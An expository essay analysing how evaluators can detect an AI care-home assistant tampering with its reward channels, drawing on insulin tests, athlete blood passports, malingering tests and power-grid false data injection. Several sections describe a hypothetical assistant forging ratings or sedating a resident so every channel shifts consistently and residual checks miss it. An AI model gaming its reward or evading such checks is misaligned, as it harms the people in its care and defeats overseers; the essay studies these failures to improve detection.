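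When the second channel correlates with the self-rating at less than 0.5, subtracting it adds more noise than it removes. An evaluator would then do better to ignore the second channel and flag every unusual self-rating, which would catch 52% of these forgeries with the same rate of false alarms. The weighted column corrects this problem by subtracting only the part of the self-rating that the second channel predicts, which is *r* times its reading. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

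With that correction, the second channel never makes the check worse, but at a correlation of 0.28 it raises the detection rate only from 52% to 55%. Adding two more channels that correlate at 0.28 with the self-rating and with each other raises it to 58%. So at the level of agreement typical of reports on young people, most of the detection comes from the self-rating's own history.

Most alarms would also be false, because tampering is presumably rare. Suppose the assistant tampers on 1% of evenings and the evaluator uses the simple comparison at *r* = 0.28. Out of 10,000 evenings, 100 involve tampering, and the check flags 38 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest evenings, which is 495. Only 38 of the 533 alarms, about 7%, are real. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other correlations. Even at 0.8, about 85% of alarms are false.

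An alarm still makes tampering about seven times as likely, which may justify a quick look at the file but would be a poor reason to switch off the assistant or accuse a nurse. If the evaluator raised the limit until only one honest evening in a thousand crossed it, about a third of alarms would be real, but the check would catch only 5% of forgeries.

### Disagreement that carries information

These calculations treat honest disagreement as noise. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* that much of the disagreement between reports on young people is informative. Many children behave differently at home and at school, so a parent and a teacher can give different reports and both be right.

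In one study of preschool children, independent observers assessed disruptive behaviour directly. When only the parent or only the teacher reported such behaviour, the observers' assessments also suggested that it depended on the setting. Disagreement can also predict what happens to a patient. Adolescents entering acute care were especially likely to receive regular antipsychotic drugs or spend time in locked seclusion if their parents reported serious inward problems that the adolescents themselves didn't report.

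The lack of improvement over time supports this view. A review of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 found an average correlation of 0.28, and the average was the same in studies from 1989 to 2014. If poor questionnaires had caused most of the disagreement, better ones should have reduced it. Another explanation is that depressed parents notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour. De Los Reyes and colleagues find the evidence for that weaker, but they accept that rater bias may explain some of the disagreement. De Los Reyes and Epkins (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, also conclude from 12 years of research that these disagreements often contain useful information.

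In the care home, the nurse might rate the resident 7 after seeing her at lunch with friends. The resident rates herself 4 when she is alone in the evening, after another day without a call from her son. An evaluator who treats the gap only as possible tampering would look for a forged rating and miss that she is lonely in the evenings.

The same reasoning can help a dishonest assistant hide its tampering. If it raises only the nurse's daytime ratings, they look like those of a resident who enjoys company and dislikes being alone. The home could test that explanation by asking someone else who was at lunch, such as the activities organiser. If two people watched the same lunch and rated the resident differently, the setting can't explain the gap, although a difference in their standards still could.

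### Baselines and repeated readings

Most of the correlations between informants describe differences across people, such as whether the residents whom staff rate highly also rate themselves highly. Personal baselines remove permanent gaps between informants' ratings, such as those left by a nurse who marks everyone strictly. If these gaps made up half the variance of the difference at *r* = 0.28, removing them would raise the detection rate of the simple comparison from 38% to 65% for a forgery of the same size.

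This doesn't improve the comparison between felt stress and the watch, because Siepe and colleagues had already measured each student against their own average and still found an association of 0.026. A home could instead estimate the link separately for each resident and use the wristband only for those whose reports it matches. That takes a lot of data. With 200 matched readings, the margin of error on one person's correlation is about 0.14 either way, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from 0 but not one of 0.05.

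The link may also change with time. In the two groups of the Dutch study that took part in summer, it was weaker for stress and stronger for tiredness and sleep. In one of these groups, the average link for stress was zero. The researchers could only speculate about the cause, but the expectations a home set in January might be wrong by July.

Repeated readings help more if the tampering continues. If the assistant makes the same forgery on four evenings and the evaluator averages them, the detection rate of the simple comparison at *r* = 0.28 rises from 38% to about 92%. With a week of readings, the evaluator can set a much stricter limit. If the assistant tampers throughout 1% of weeks, and only one in a thousand weeks without tampering crosses the limit, the check would catch about 87% of the tampered weeks, and about 90% of its alarms would be real.

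Those figures assume that chance disagreements are unrelated from one evening to the next. But an infection can raise the resident's pulse all week, or a new nurse can score strictly on every shift. If half of the variance in the disagreement came from causes that lasted all week, the strict limit would catch only about 14% of tampered weeks. A long baseline wouldn't correct for a disturbance that began that week.

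### Agreement that comes from a shared source

Two channels can agree closely because both reflect the person's underlying state, as the evaluator hopes, or because something else influences both.

Conversation is one influence that separate measurements can share. *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking* describes carers thinking aloud as they rated people with dementia. To judge loneliness, they considered how much company the person had had and what the person told them, such as that they missed someone or wanted to talk. A change in what the resident says can therefore reach the evaluator twice, through her self-report and the caregiver's observation. A false reading shown to the resident may also alter the rating she gives.

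Engel and colleagues warn that caregivers in some of the studies they reviewed may have helped the person with dementia to answer. If so, the two ratings would agree partly because the caregiver influenced both. Agreement was also slightly higher when caregivers were asked to guess the person's own answer. This instruction may bring the ratings closer together but make the caregiver's rating less useful as a separate judgement.

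Garmin's stress and body battery scores also use the same heart and movement data, so a loose strap could make both wrong while they still agree. Even separate bodily sensors may agree because they all pick up the orienting response, the body's automatic reaction to something new, and that agreement wouldn't show the evaluator how the person feels.

A majority vote doesn't resolve these disagreements either. In the English care homes, staff and relatives agreed with each other more closely than either group agreed with the residents, so a vote among the three would often overrule a resident about her own life in favor of two people who judge it from outside.

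A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of extra channels. Suppose *n* channels have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent channels. With four channels and a correlation of 0.5 between errors, this comes to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. Adding channels of the same kind soon stops helping, because at that correlation even a hundred of them count as fewer than two.

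This loss doesn't show up in the residuals, because shared errors cancel out of them. If each channel's error has a standard deviation of 1, the error of the four-channel average has a standard deviation of about 0.79. An evaluator who estimated this from the scatter among the channels, assuming independent errors, would get about 0.35, less than half the actual value.

When honest readings share some of their error, they lie closer together, so a forgery in one channel is easier to notice. In the care-home example, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 and the forgery of 2 points gave a test statistic of 3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the evaluator accounts for it, the statistic doubles to 6, unless the nurse has copied the forged rating.

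A correlation alone can't show whether the nurse agrees with the resident because both are describing the same day or because the nurse has copied the resident's answer. Engel and colleagues call for blinded studies, which here would mean that neither rater sees the other's answers. The home could ask some nurses to write their rating before they see the resident's entry, then check whether they agree with the resident less closely than nurses who have seen it. But a nurse who hasn't seen the entry may still have heard the resident describe her day.

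## What have cross-checks caught in medicine and sport?

For decades, doctors and anti-doping laboratories have compared different measurements of the same person's body to detect whether someone has interfered with it. Many of the relationships they rely on are much stronger than the one between a smartwatch's readings and its wearer's mood, so their record shows how well cross-checking works under good conditions.

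### Unexplained low blood sugar

Adults who don't have diabetes rarely have blood sugar low enough to cause symptoms such as sweating, shaking, confusion or loss of consciousness. One possible cause is an insulinoma, a rare tumour of the pancreas that releases too much insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Another is a secret injection of insulin, given by the patient or someone close to them. Both cause low blood sugar and high insulin, so doctors need another measurement to tell them apart.

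The pancreas makes insulin by splitting a larger molecule, proinsulin, into insulin and a leftover fragment, C-peptide. It releases the two in equal amounts (*Insights into insulin analog cross-reactivity*), whereas insulin from a pharmacy comes without C-peptide. According to *Non-Diabetic Hypoglycemia* (Looi and Lawler, 2025), injected insulin also makes a healthy pancreas produce less of its own, so the C-peptide in the blood falls. High insulin with low C-peptide therefore points to an injection.

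Some diabetes tablets, such as the sulfonylureas, lower blood sugar by making the pancreas release insulin. C-peptide rises too, and the results match those of an insulinoma, so doctors test the patient's blood or urine for the drug itself.

The table simplifies one in *Hypoglycemia* (2025), a chapter of the online medical textbook Endotext. The chapter adapted its table from the Endocrine Society's 2009 guideline. The society's 2023 guideline, *Management of Individuals With Diabetes at High Risk for Hypoglycemia*, updated only the parts about diabetes. In the table, "high" means higher than it should be when blood sugar is low. Ketones are a fuel that the body makes from fat when sugar runs short, and insulin suppresses them.

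| Cause of the low blood sugar | Insulin | C-peptide | Ketones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected insulin | Very high | Low | Low |
| Insulinoma | High | High | Low |
| Drug that releases the body's own insulin | High | High | Low |
| Antibodies that bind insulin | Very high | Very high in total, low in its free form | Low |
| Tumour that makes IGF-II, a hormone similar to insulin | Low | Low | Low |
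| Cause unrelated to insulin or IGF-II | Low | Low | High |

Secret use is common enough to justify these tests. Oueslati, Terzi and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and characteristics of factitious hypoglycaemia in non‐diabetic patients*, reviewed 70 people without diabetes admitted to a hospital in Tunis to investigate low blood sugar. Eleven (16%) had caused it themselves, six by using insulin. In an earlier study of patients without diabetes whose insulin and C-peptide were both too high, 37% tested positive for a sulfonylurea. Without a drug test, doctors might have looked for a tumour in all of those patients.

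*Discordant Timing of Hypoglycemic Agent Screening Causing Delayed Diagnosis of Sulfonylurea-Induced Hypoglycemia* (Folick, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which doctors ordered a drug screen but still ended up searching for a tumour. An ambulance crew found a 66-year-old woman unconscious, and her insulin, C-peptide and proinsulin were all high. The hospital's first drug screen found nothing, but it used blood drawn about a day later and a method less sensitive than some others. Doctors scanned her abdomen for a tumour and sent her home, but she was back the next day. This time they tested blood drawn when she arrived and found glipizide, a sulfonylurea. One of her medicine bottles was labelled as a different drug but contained glipizide tablets.

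The two kinds of tablet look alike, so a pharmacist may have made a mistake. A psychiatric evaluation didn't lead to a firm diagnosis of deliberate deception. The drug test showed what was in her blood, but it couldn't show who had put it there or why.

The comparison also fails when one of its measurements is wrong. *Importance of Insulin Immunoassays in the Diagnosis of Factitious Hypoglycemia* (Nalbantoğlu Elmas, Demir and colleagues, 2014) describes two children with diabetes whose blood sugar kept falling. The first tests showed low insulin and low C-peptide, which seemed to rule out extra injections. Other insulin tests found high insulin with low C-peptide, and the doctors concluded that someone had secretly given the children insulin. An injection that the insulin test misses can look like an IGF-II tumour, because the undetected insulin still suppresses ketones.

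Some patients mislead their doctors for years. *When a Histologic Diagnosis Becomes Factitious* (Teixeira, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes a 43-year-old woman who had episodes of low blood sugar for 13 years. Early results suggested that her pancreas was overproducing insulin. Tests for sulfonylureas and antibodies were negative, and scans showed no tumour. The eventual diagnosis was factitious disorder, in which people fake or cause their own illness.

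Cross-checks can also suggest tampering where there was none. In insulin autoimmune syndrome, a person's antibodies bind insulin after a meal and release it later, when it's no longer needed. Insulin is then very high while free C-peptide is low, which a doctor could mistake for a sign of injected insulin. Testing for the antibodies protects the patient from a false accusation.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

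The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. The passport records an athlete's test results over time, and experts examine it for the effects of doping rather than for a particular drug. The International Testing Agency's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists three parts, which cover blood manipulation, steroids and growth hormone.

Some endurance athletes manipulate their blood to carry more oxygen to their muscles. Transfusions raise the level of haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. So does erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes bone marrow produce more red cells and is available as a drug. Some people naturally have a lot of haemoglobin, so a high reading isn't proof of doping. The passport therefore also records reticulocytes, young red cells that left the marrow within the last day or two.

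The OFF score combines the two. *CERA Detection and Stability in Blood Versus Urine* gives the formula as

OFF = *H* − 60√*R*

where *H* is haemoglobin in grams per litre and *R* is the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes. An athlete with 150 g/L and 1% scores 150 − 60 × 1 = 90. An athlete with 170 g/L and 0.25% scores 170 − 60 × 0.5 = 140.

The second athlete has a lot of haemoglobin but is making few new red cells. This happens after a transfusion or a course of EPO, because the body slows production when it has extra red cells. While EPO is still driving production, the score can be low instead. For example, 160 g/L of haemoglobin and 2.25% new red cells give a score of only 70. Officials therefore look for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

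Each athlete has individual limits, which the passport software updates after every test. Before the first test, it knows only how haemoglobin varies in the population. Let *μ* be the population average, *B* the variance between different athletes' usual levels, and *W* the variance of one athlete's readings around their own level. In a simple version of the model, after *n* readings with an average of *ȳ*, the best estimate of the athlete's usual level is

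*m* = (*μ*/*B* + *nȳ*/*W*) / (1/*B* + *n*/*W*)

and 99% of honest readings at the next test should fall within

*m* ± 2.58 √(*W* + 1/(1/*B* + *n*/*W*)).

Suppose *μ* is 150 g/L, and the standard deviation is 8 between athletes and 5 within one athlete. The limits at the first test are 126 and 174. After five readings that average 138, they are 125 and 153. A reading of 165 would pass at the first test but raise a flag at the sixth. This partly solves the problem of the care-home assistant that has inflated ratings since its first day, because the baseline depends on the population average as well as the early readings. However, the population average has less influence as readings accumulate.

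A flag alone doesn't prove doping, so experts review the flagged samples. The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *World Athletics v Chepkwony* (2026) describes one such review. Officials had collected 17 blood samples from a Kenyan distance runner between September 2022 and January 2025. In two samples from August 2024, haemoglobin was within his limits but reticulocytes were too low, and in one of them the OFF score was too high. Three experts agreed that doping was highly likely and thought the pattern fitted the period after a course of EPO.

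The runner denied doping and argued that the readings were unreliable. His expert blamed the low reticulocytes in one sample on cold during its 50-hour journey. The rules test for damage in transit with a stability score, which is three times the average temperature in degrees Celsius plus the hours between collection and analysis. The score must stay below 85, and the two disputed samples scored 64 and 43. Officials had already invalidated an earlier sample because of sub-zero conditions in transit. The runner also offered a private blood test from the same day as the second disputed sample, but the clinic hadn't measured reticulocytes. The tribunal rejected his arguments and banned him for four years.

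### What slips past the passport

EPO doesn't always disturb the balance between haemoglobin and young red blood cells enough to be detected. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011), ten volunteers received repeated small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The total haemoglobin in their bodies rose by 10%, about as much as two bags of reinfused blood would add. The passport software flagged none of them as suspicious during the treatment.

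The researchers measured total haemoglobin separately, by having the volunteers breathe a little carbon monoxide, which binds to it. The passport uses the concentration of haemoglobin in a blood sample, which also depends on how much fluid the blood contains. The volunteers' total haemoglobin had risen, as a doper would want, but the readings the software compared still looked normal.

The passport did better in a trial of cyclists, where it identified 91.3% of those who had taken EPO, according to *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*. One of the riders it missed had blood readings much like those of a rider on a placebo. The paper warns that detection could be worse in practice, where athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they took them.

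Readings also vary without tampering. *Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes* lists exercise and the environment among the factors that complicate a passport. To study natural variation, the researchers took monthly blood samples for a year from 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 moderately trained people. Because exercise can alter readings, athletes have to wait after exercising before they give a passport blood sample. Sport Integrity Australia (2026) announced that the wait would fall from two hours to 60 minutes on 1 April 2026, the same as for nearly all other blood samples.

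WADA has also widened what it tests for. In 2023 it added blood markers of steroid use and the growth-hormone part of the passport. A new technical document on detecting another person's red cells took effect in January 2026, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA issues revised and New Technical Guidance on Dried Blood Spot Testing* (2025). UKAD's *The 2026 Prohibited List* explains that athletes may no longer have blood withdrawn, even if they never put it back, except for donation, medical tests, doping control or approved research. Bloodletting as a treatment now requires an exemption.

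These changes add evidence and close some loopholes, but in its May 2026 decision the tribunal still described the blood passport in terms of haemoglobin, reticulocytes and the OFF score. WADA's research priorities include new markers and methods that analyse many measurements together.

### Testosterone and its origin

Anti-doping laboratories use another natural balance to detect testosterone doping, which builds muscle. The body makes both testosterone and epitestosterone, a closely related steroid that doesn't build muscle. In many people, the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone in urine (the T/E ratio) is close to 1. Taking testosterone raises this ratio because epitestosterone doesn't rise to match.

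According to *Current Insights into the Steroidal Module of the Athlete Biological Passport*, sports officials adopted the test in 1982 and treated a ratio of 6 or more as suspicious. That limit came mainly from data on 97 sports students and 1,291 samples from athletes. WADA lowered it to 4 in 2004.

A single limit on the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone can miss testosterone use and flag people who haven't taken any. People's ratios cluster around 1.0 and 0.16, largely because of a gene that affects how the body excretes testosterone. *The Impact of Genetics and Hormonal Contraceptives on the Steroid Profile* reports that people who lack both copies of the gene may stay below the limit of 4 even after taking testosterone. Other people are naturally above the limit. Alcohol can raise the ratio, especially in women, and hormonal contraceptives can raise it by reducing epitestosterone.

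Laboratories therefore needed a way to find out where the testosterone had come from. Manufacturers usually make testosterone from plant material, which gives it slightly less carbon-13, a rare, heavier form of carbon, than the body's own. Researchers introduced a test for this difference in 1994, and laboratories began using it routinely on suspicious samples in the late 1990s. The test can detect doping and can also clear athletes whose ratio is naturally high.

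One woman's ratio was stable for five years except in two samples, both of which contained high levels of a substance the body makes from alcohol. The isotope test found only testosterone that her own body had made, and the laboratory left both ratios out of her passport. In another case, a man's high ratio fell sharply in a way no known form of doping would explain. Officials confirmed that he had a medical condition, which had forced him out of competition for a time.

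Laboratories use individual limits, which WADA added for steroids in 2014, to decide which samples to send for the isotope test. One athlete's usual ratio was about 0.1, so his limit was 0.28, less than a tenth of the general one. The Cologne laboratory found more doping cases after the change, although it ran about as many isotope tests as before. Some of the new cases came from samples with ratios below 1.

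The isotope test can miss some manufactured testosterone because its carbon signature falls within the natural range. This overlap is largest for athletes from northern Europe. Hydrogen isotope signatures also overlap. Blood tests can instead detect testosterone esters, chemically modified forms of testosterone found in many injections. The human body never makes these esters, so finding one is direct evidence of doping.

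### Urine that doesn't fit, or fits too well

Swapping a urine sample is a form of channel tampering that the steroid record often exposes, because a stranger's urine rarely matches the athlete's earlier results. In one case from Cologne, the early readings varied in a way that neither doping nor any of the usual disturbances would explain. DNA tests showed that two stored samples came from different people, and comparison with a new blood sample showed which one was the athlete's. The laboratory concluded that four of the first six samples had come from someone else.

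AthleticsAfrica's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins* describes larger investigations that used the same approach. Passport data helped uncover swapped samples among Russian athletes in 2007, in weightlifting in 2017 and more recently in Georgian rugby. The article republishes WADA's own account of its successes, which includes no estimate of how many swaps went unnoticed.

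Too much agreement can also be suspicious. Investigators have found identical steroid profiles in samples from different athletes because someone had divided one batch of urine among them. It is harder to detect when an athlete substitutes their own urine from an earlier day, because the DNA matches and the steroids look right. But genuine samples differ a little from day to day in their steroids, traces of food and other contents, so two that are nearly identical deserve a closer look. The tests in the care-home example check only for residuals that are too large. An evaluator could also check whether they have become too small, since an assistant that copies one good evening's data into the next would leave less variation than real data has.

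### Complaints, test scores and behaviour

People sometimes fake or exaggerate symptoms to win compensation, avoid military service or escape prosecution. Psychologists call this malingering. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* estimates that malingering occurs in about 29% of personal injury cases, 30% of disability cases and 19% of criminal cases, but 8% of medical cases.

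Examiners look for exaggerated symptoms by comparing what people say about their symptoms with their test results, behaviour and records. For example, someone may say they can't form new memories but describe in detail the roadworks they passed on the way to the appointment. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, a review, includes a widely used set of criteria from 1999. Under these criteria, the examiner must find an outside incentive and evidence of exaggeration in test results, self-report or both, and must find that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explains that evidence. An older set, from 1994, also counts contradictions between the person's account and what other sources report.

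In 2020, Elisabeth Sherman, Daniel Slick and Grant Iverson revised the 1999 criteria, extending them from memory and thinking to bodily and psychiatric complaints. They also defined more clearly which inconsistencies count as compelling and which conditions exclude a finding of malingering.

Many validity tests look difficult but are easy even for people with real memory problems. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see a series of pictures and then pick the one they saw from each of 50 pairs. Someone who remembers none of the pictures should get about 25 right by guessing, and has a 1.6% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person recognised the correct pictures and avoided them. Few people who exaggerate score that low, so examiners usually set the pass mark higher, at a score that most patients with genuine injuries reach. This catches more exaggeration but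 also fails some honest patients.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology*, used a similar test to sort 420 people with severe brain injuries into malingering, partly cooperative and fully cooperative groups, then compared the groups' intelligence scores, brain responses and reported symptoms. This comparison can show which results go together, but it can't show how often the test misjudged someone, because the test defined the groups.

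Informal signs of malingering often produce false alarms. The warning signs in DSM-IV-TR, an earlier edition of the American psychiatric manual, include a marked gap between a person's complaints and the objective findings. *Detection of malingering* cites data suggesting that around 80% of positive results from these signs may be false. Structured tests do better but miss many people who are feigning. *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers* reports that the SIRS-2, a long interview about unlikely symptoms, wrongly flags about 6% of honest people and catches only 37% of those who are feigning.

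A positive result is therefore more reliable where malingering is more common. If 30% of people are malingering, as in disability cases, about 73% of those the interview flags are malingering. If 8% are, as in ordinary medical cases, the figure drops to 36%.

Giving several tests catches more people but, as with the Barcelona laboratory's limits, adds to the false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 10% of honest people and the errors are independent, the totals are:

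| Tests given | Honest people who fail at least one | Honest people who fail at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |

An examiner who gives ten tests and treats two failures as proof would wrongly accuse about a quarter of honest people. The actual figure differs because real tests share some errors. Someone with severe dementia, for example, may honestly fail several tests for the same reason. The examiner should therefore set the limit on failures for the tests as a whole.

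### When the observer is the tamperer

Young children can't describe their own symptoms well, so doctors rely on parents. A few parents invent symptoms or cause them. British doctors call this fabricated or induced illness, also known as Munchausen syndrome by proxy. *Munchausen by Internet* recounts the two cases Roy Meadow presented when he first described it in 1977. One mother had put her own blood into her baby's urine sample, and the other had poisoned her toddler with salt.

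The first mother tampered with a channel, and a fresh sample collected by a nurse would have contradicted it. The second mother made her toddler really ill by salt poisoning, so the blood tests, the symptoms and her description of them can all agree.

Doctors look for conflicts between the parent's account and what other people can observe. *Don't Judge a Book by Its Cover* lists warning signs including normal test results, treatment that doesn't help, and symptoms that appear only when the carer is present. In *Where Reality and Fantasy Collide*, a mother reported fevers and bleeding and supplied photographs. The symptoms always appeared at home or at night in hospital, staff never saw them, and laboratory results never matched them. The photographs added little because they also came from the mother.

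Direct observation can also miss tampering. In *Munchausen by proxy syndrome mimicking systemic autoinflammatory disease*, doctors watched a patient closely in hospital for three weeks and saw no interference by the mother, while the symptoms continued. They became more suspicious when blisters suddenly appeared on healthy skin and one pupil stayed wide after eye drops that normally shrink it, which can happen when another drug blocks the drops. The doctors consulted child-abuse experts, confronted both parents in the presence of a psychiatrist and the youth welfare service, and separated the mother from the patient.

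Separating a patient from the suspected tamperer stops that person from tampering with any of the measurements, so a sudden recovery is useful evidence. It isn't conclusive, because some illnesses come and go and a hospital may change the treatment at the same time. Separation also harms a sick child whose parent has done nothing wrong.

*Differentiating Psychosomatic, Somatopsychic, Multisystem Illnesses and Medical Uncertainty* warns that doctors sometimes diagnose Munchausen syndrome by proxy after a mere disagreement with a parent. The psychiatric criteria require deliberate deception, and true cases are extremely rare. *A fatal case of Munchausen syndrome by proxy in the father–daughter dyad* (2026), however, argues that official figures almost certainly underestimate the problem, partly because abusers often seem attentive and devoted.

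Doctors can't tell the two kinds of parent apart by their devotion, and some of the published warning signs have the same weakness. Medical knowledge, requests for second opinions and frequent hospital stays are also to be expected when a child has a rare disease. In its 2021 guidance, Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health uses the term "perplexing presentation" when warning signs exist but the child is in no immediate serious danger. The College asks doctors to establish the child's actual state of health before drawing conclusions about the parents.

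### Where the interference enters

Whether these checks work depends on where the interference acts. If it acts on a shared cause of the measurements, they can change together and still agree. Injected insulin bypasses the pancreas, so C-peptide doesn't rise with it, but a sulfonylurea makes the pancreas release both insulin and C-peptide. Similarly, a false report of a fever doesn't change the thermometer reading, but an infection that a carer has caused raises the child's temperature and makes the report true.

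Detecting EPO also depends on the timing of doses. EPO acts on the bone marrow, which supplies both the haemoglobin and the young red cells that the passport compares. A large course still shows up because the body makes fewer new red cells afterwards, while the extra ones remain in the blood. Small, repeated doses disturb this pattern much less.

The care-home sedative resembles the sulfonylurea. It changes the resident's condition, which affects her pulse, her own rating and the nurse's rating, so it can improve all three. The home also has no check as reliable as C-peptide, because the body doesn't release any substance in a fixed proportion to real happiness.

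## Why does changing the person leave the measurements consistent?

A forged rating conflicts with the other three channels, but a change to the resident herself can affect all four. The more evenly it affects them, the less likely the cross-check is to detect it.

### The arrows between the agent and its reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents such problems as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to their effects. In a diagram of the care home, one arrow runs from the assistant's actions to the resident's underlying state. An arrow runs from her state to each of the four channels, and another from each channel to the reward. If the assistant can forge a rating, the diagram has an extra arrow directly from its actions to that channel.

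Her wellbeing depends on her state, but also on things like whether she has company and whether her son still takes an interest in her. No arrow runs from wellbeing to the reward. The channels are normally good evidence about wellbeing because the things that make her life better, such as a visit, also improve her state. A sedative can produce the same readings without any of those things.

In the 2019 paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Influencing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's actions, through that thing, to its reward. The resident's state lies on such a path, and so does any channel the assistant can edit. Her wellbeing doesn't, so the assistant improves it only as a side effect of improving her state. A diagram can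 rule out an instrumental goal, but it can't show that an agent will act on one.

One proposed remedy is to remove the incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train an agent to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. This could suit a system that recommends videos, which can earn reward without changing anyone's beliefs. But the care-home assistant's job is to improve the resident's state. If its developers ignored every effect that passed through her state, the assistant could raise its reward only by editing the records.

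### A change that fits perfectly

Suppose a change raises all four channels 2 points above the resident's usual levels, giving departures of (2, 2, 2, 2). The fitted state is 2 and every residual is 0.

Her son moving to the same town could produce those four numbers, but so could a sedative, if staff also took her on enough walks to raise the score from the log. Drowsy calm and contentment are different conditions of body and mind, but the model reduces each to a single number, and here the two numbers are the same. The check uses no other information, so it can't tell them apart.

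If the sedative doesn't affect the log, the departures are (2, 2, 2, 0), the same as for three forged readings. The squared residuals again add up to 3.0, so with the smaller error the alarm sounds, and the routine for finding the false channel picks the log. But this time none of the four readings is forged, and only the log still shows that her days haven't improved. If the evaluator discards it, the estimated improvement rises from 1.5 to 2.

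The alarm may still be useful if the evaluator doesn't just trust the majority. Staff who inspect the log will find that its entries are accurate, which gives them a reason to ask what has happened to the other three channels.

### The same result on a power grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general version of this result. They write the readings from all the meters on a grid as

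*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown states, *e* is the list of errors, and *H* is a table of loadings that gives the effect of each state on each meter. Let *x̂* be the state that best fits the honest readings. An attacker picks any error *c* to add to the estimated state and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best fit moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

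(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. If the honest readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. In the care home, *H* is a column of four 1s, so *c* = 2 gives the shift (2, 2, 2, 2).

A grid attacker needs to know *H* and have access to the meters. Liu and colleagues say both are hard to get, since power companies usually keep the layout of their systems secret and protect the equipment. They also proved that with *m* meters and *n* states, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough for such an attack. Far fewer are often enough, because each meter responds to only a few of the states. In their simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only ten to put a chosen error into one state. In the care home, *m* is 4, *n* is 1 and every channel responds to the state, so a forger needs all four.

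An agent that changes the person needs neither the table nor the access. If it raises her state by *c*, each honest channel moves by its loading times *c*, so the readings shift by exactly *Hc*, which the check can't detect. The assistant could produce this shift without knowing how the wristband works or having permission to open any file.

A more detailed model of the person can make the problem worse. The experiment with emotional pictures found that bodily signals partly vary on their own, so an evaluator might add a second state for bodily arousal to reduce false alarms. With two states, tampering with any three of the four channels is enough to produce forged readings that fit the model. If the second state affects only the wristband, any wristband reading fits, so that channel no longer helps detect tampering.

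These calculations assume that readings change linearly with the state, which is only approximately true for a grid and probably for a person. The limit doesn't depend on that assumption. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, consider grids in which the relationship is curved. The physically possible readings then form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far a set of readings is from it. If false readings stay close to the surface, a test based on the residual can't reliably distinguish them from genuine ones. This includes tests that use machine learning to find the surface from past data.

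### Why more channels of the same kind don't help

Suppose the home adds a second wristband, a sleep sensor under the mattress, a weekly questionnaire and a rating from the night nurse. If each has a loading of 1 on the resident's state, the sedative that produced (2, 2, 2, 2) now produces eight 2s, and the residuals are still 0.

Adding channels makes the estimate of her state more precise. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the fitted state is 0.5 with four channels and 0.1 with a hundred. The evaluator becomes more certain that her state has risen by 2, which is true in the model. But concluding that her life has improved by the same amount would be a mistake, and more readings of her state cannot correct it.

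Adding more measurements makes forgery harder, because the assistant has to alter more files. A new measurement also helps if it responds differently to the sedative than to a real improvement. A reaction-time test might, since drowsiness would slow her down and a visit from her son wouldn't.

### A reward and its opposite

The grid result assumes that the evaluator knows how honest channels behave. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues proved what happens without that knowledge. True rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns each one into the reward the agent observes. The function can describe either a faulty file or a sedated resident whose honest readings are high.

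Their Theorem 11 concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with its opposite. If the true reward in a situation is *r*, its opposite is 1 − *r*. The corruption function in the opposite world first turns 1 − *r* back into *r* and then does whatever the original function did. The two worlds therefore produce exactly the same observations. Here is an example with two kinds of evening:

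| Evening | True reward if the readings are honest | True reward in the opposite world | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sedated | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Over ten evenings, an assistant that always sedates the resident earns a true reward of 7 in the first world and 3 in the second. An assistant that never sedates her earns 3 in the first and 7 in the second. Because the observations are identical in both worlds, no strategy can behave differently in them, and any strategy's two totals add up to 10. An assistant that knew which world it was in would earn 7 in either, so the two regrets add up to 4. At least one of them must be 2 or more, which is half the largest possible regret. Sedating her every other evening gives a regret of exactly 2 in both worlds.

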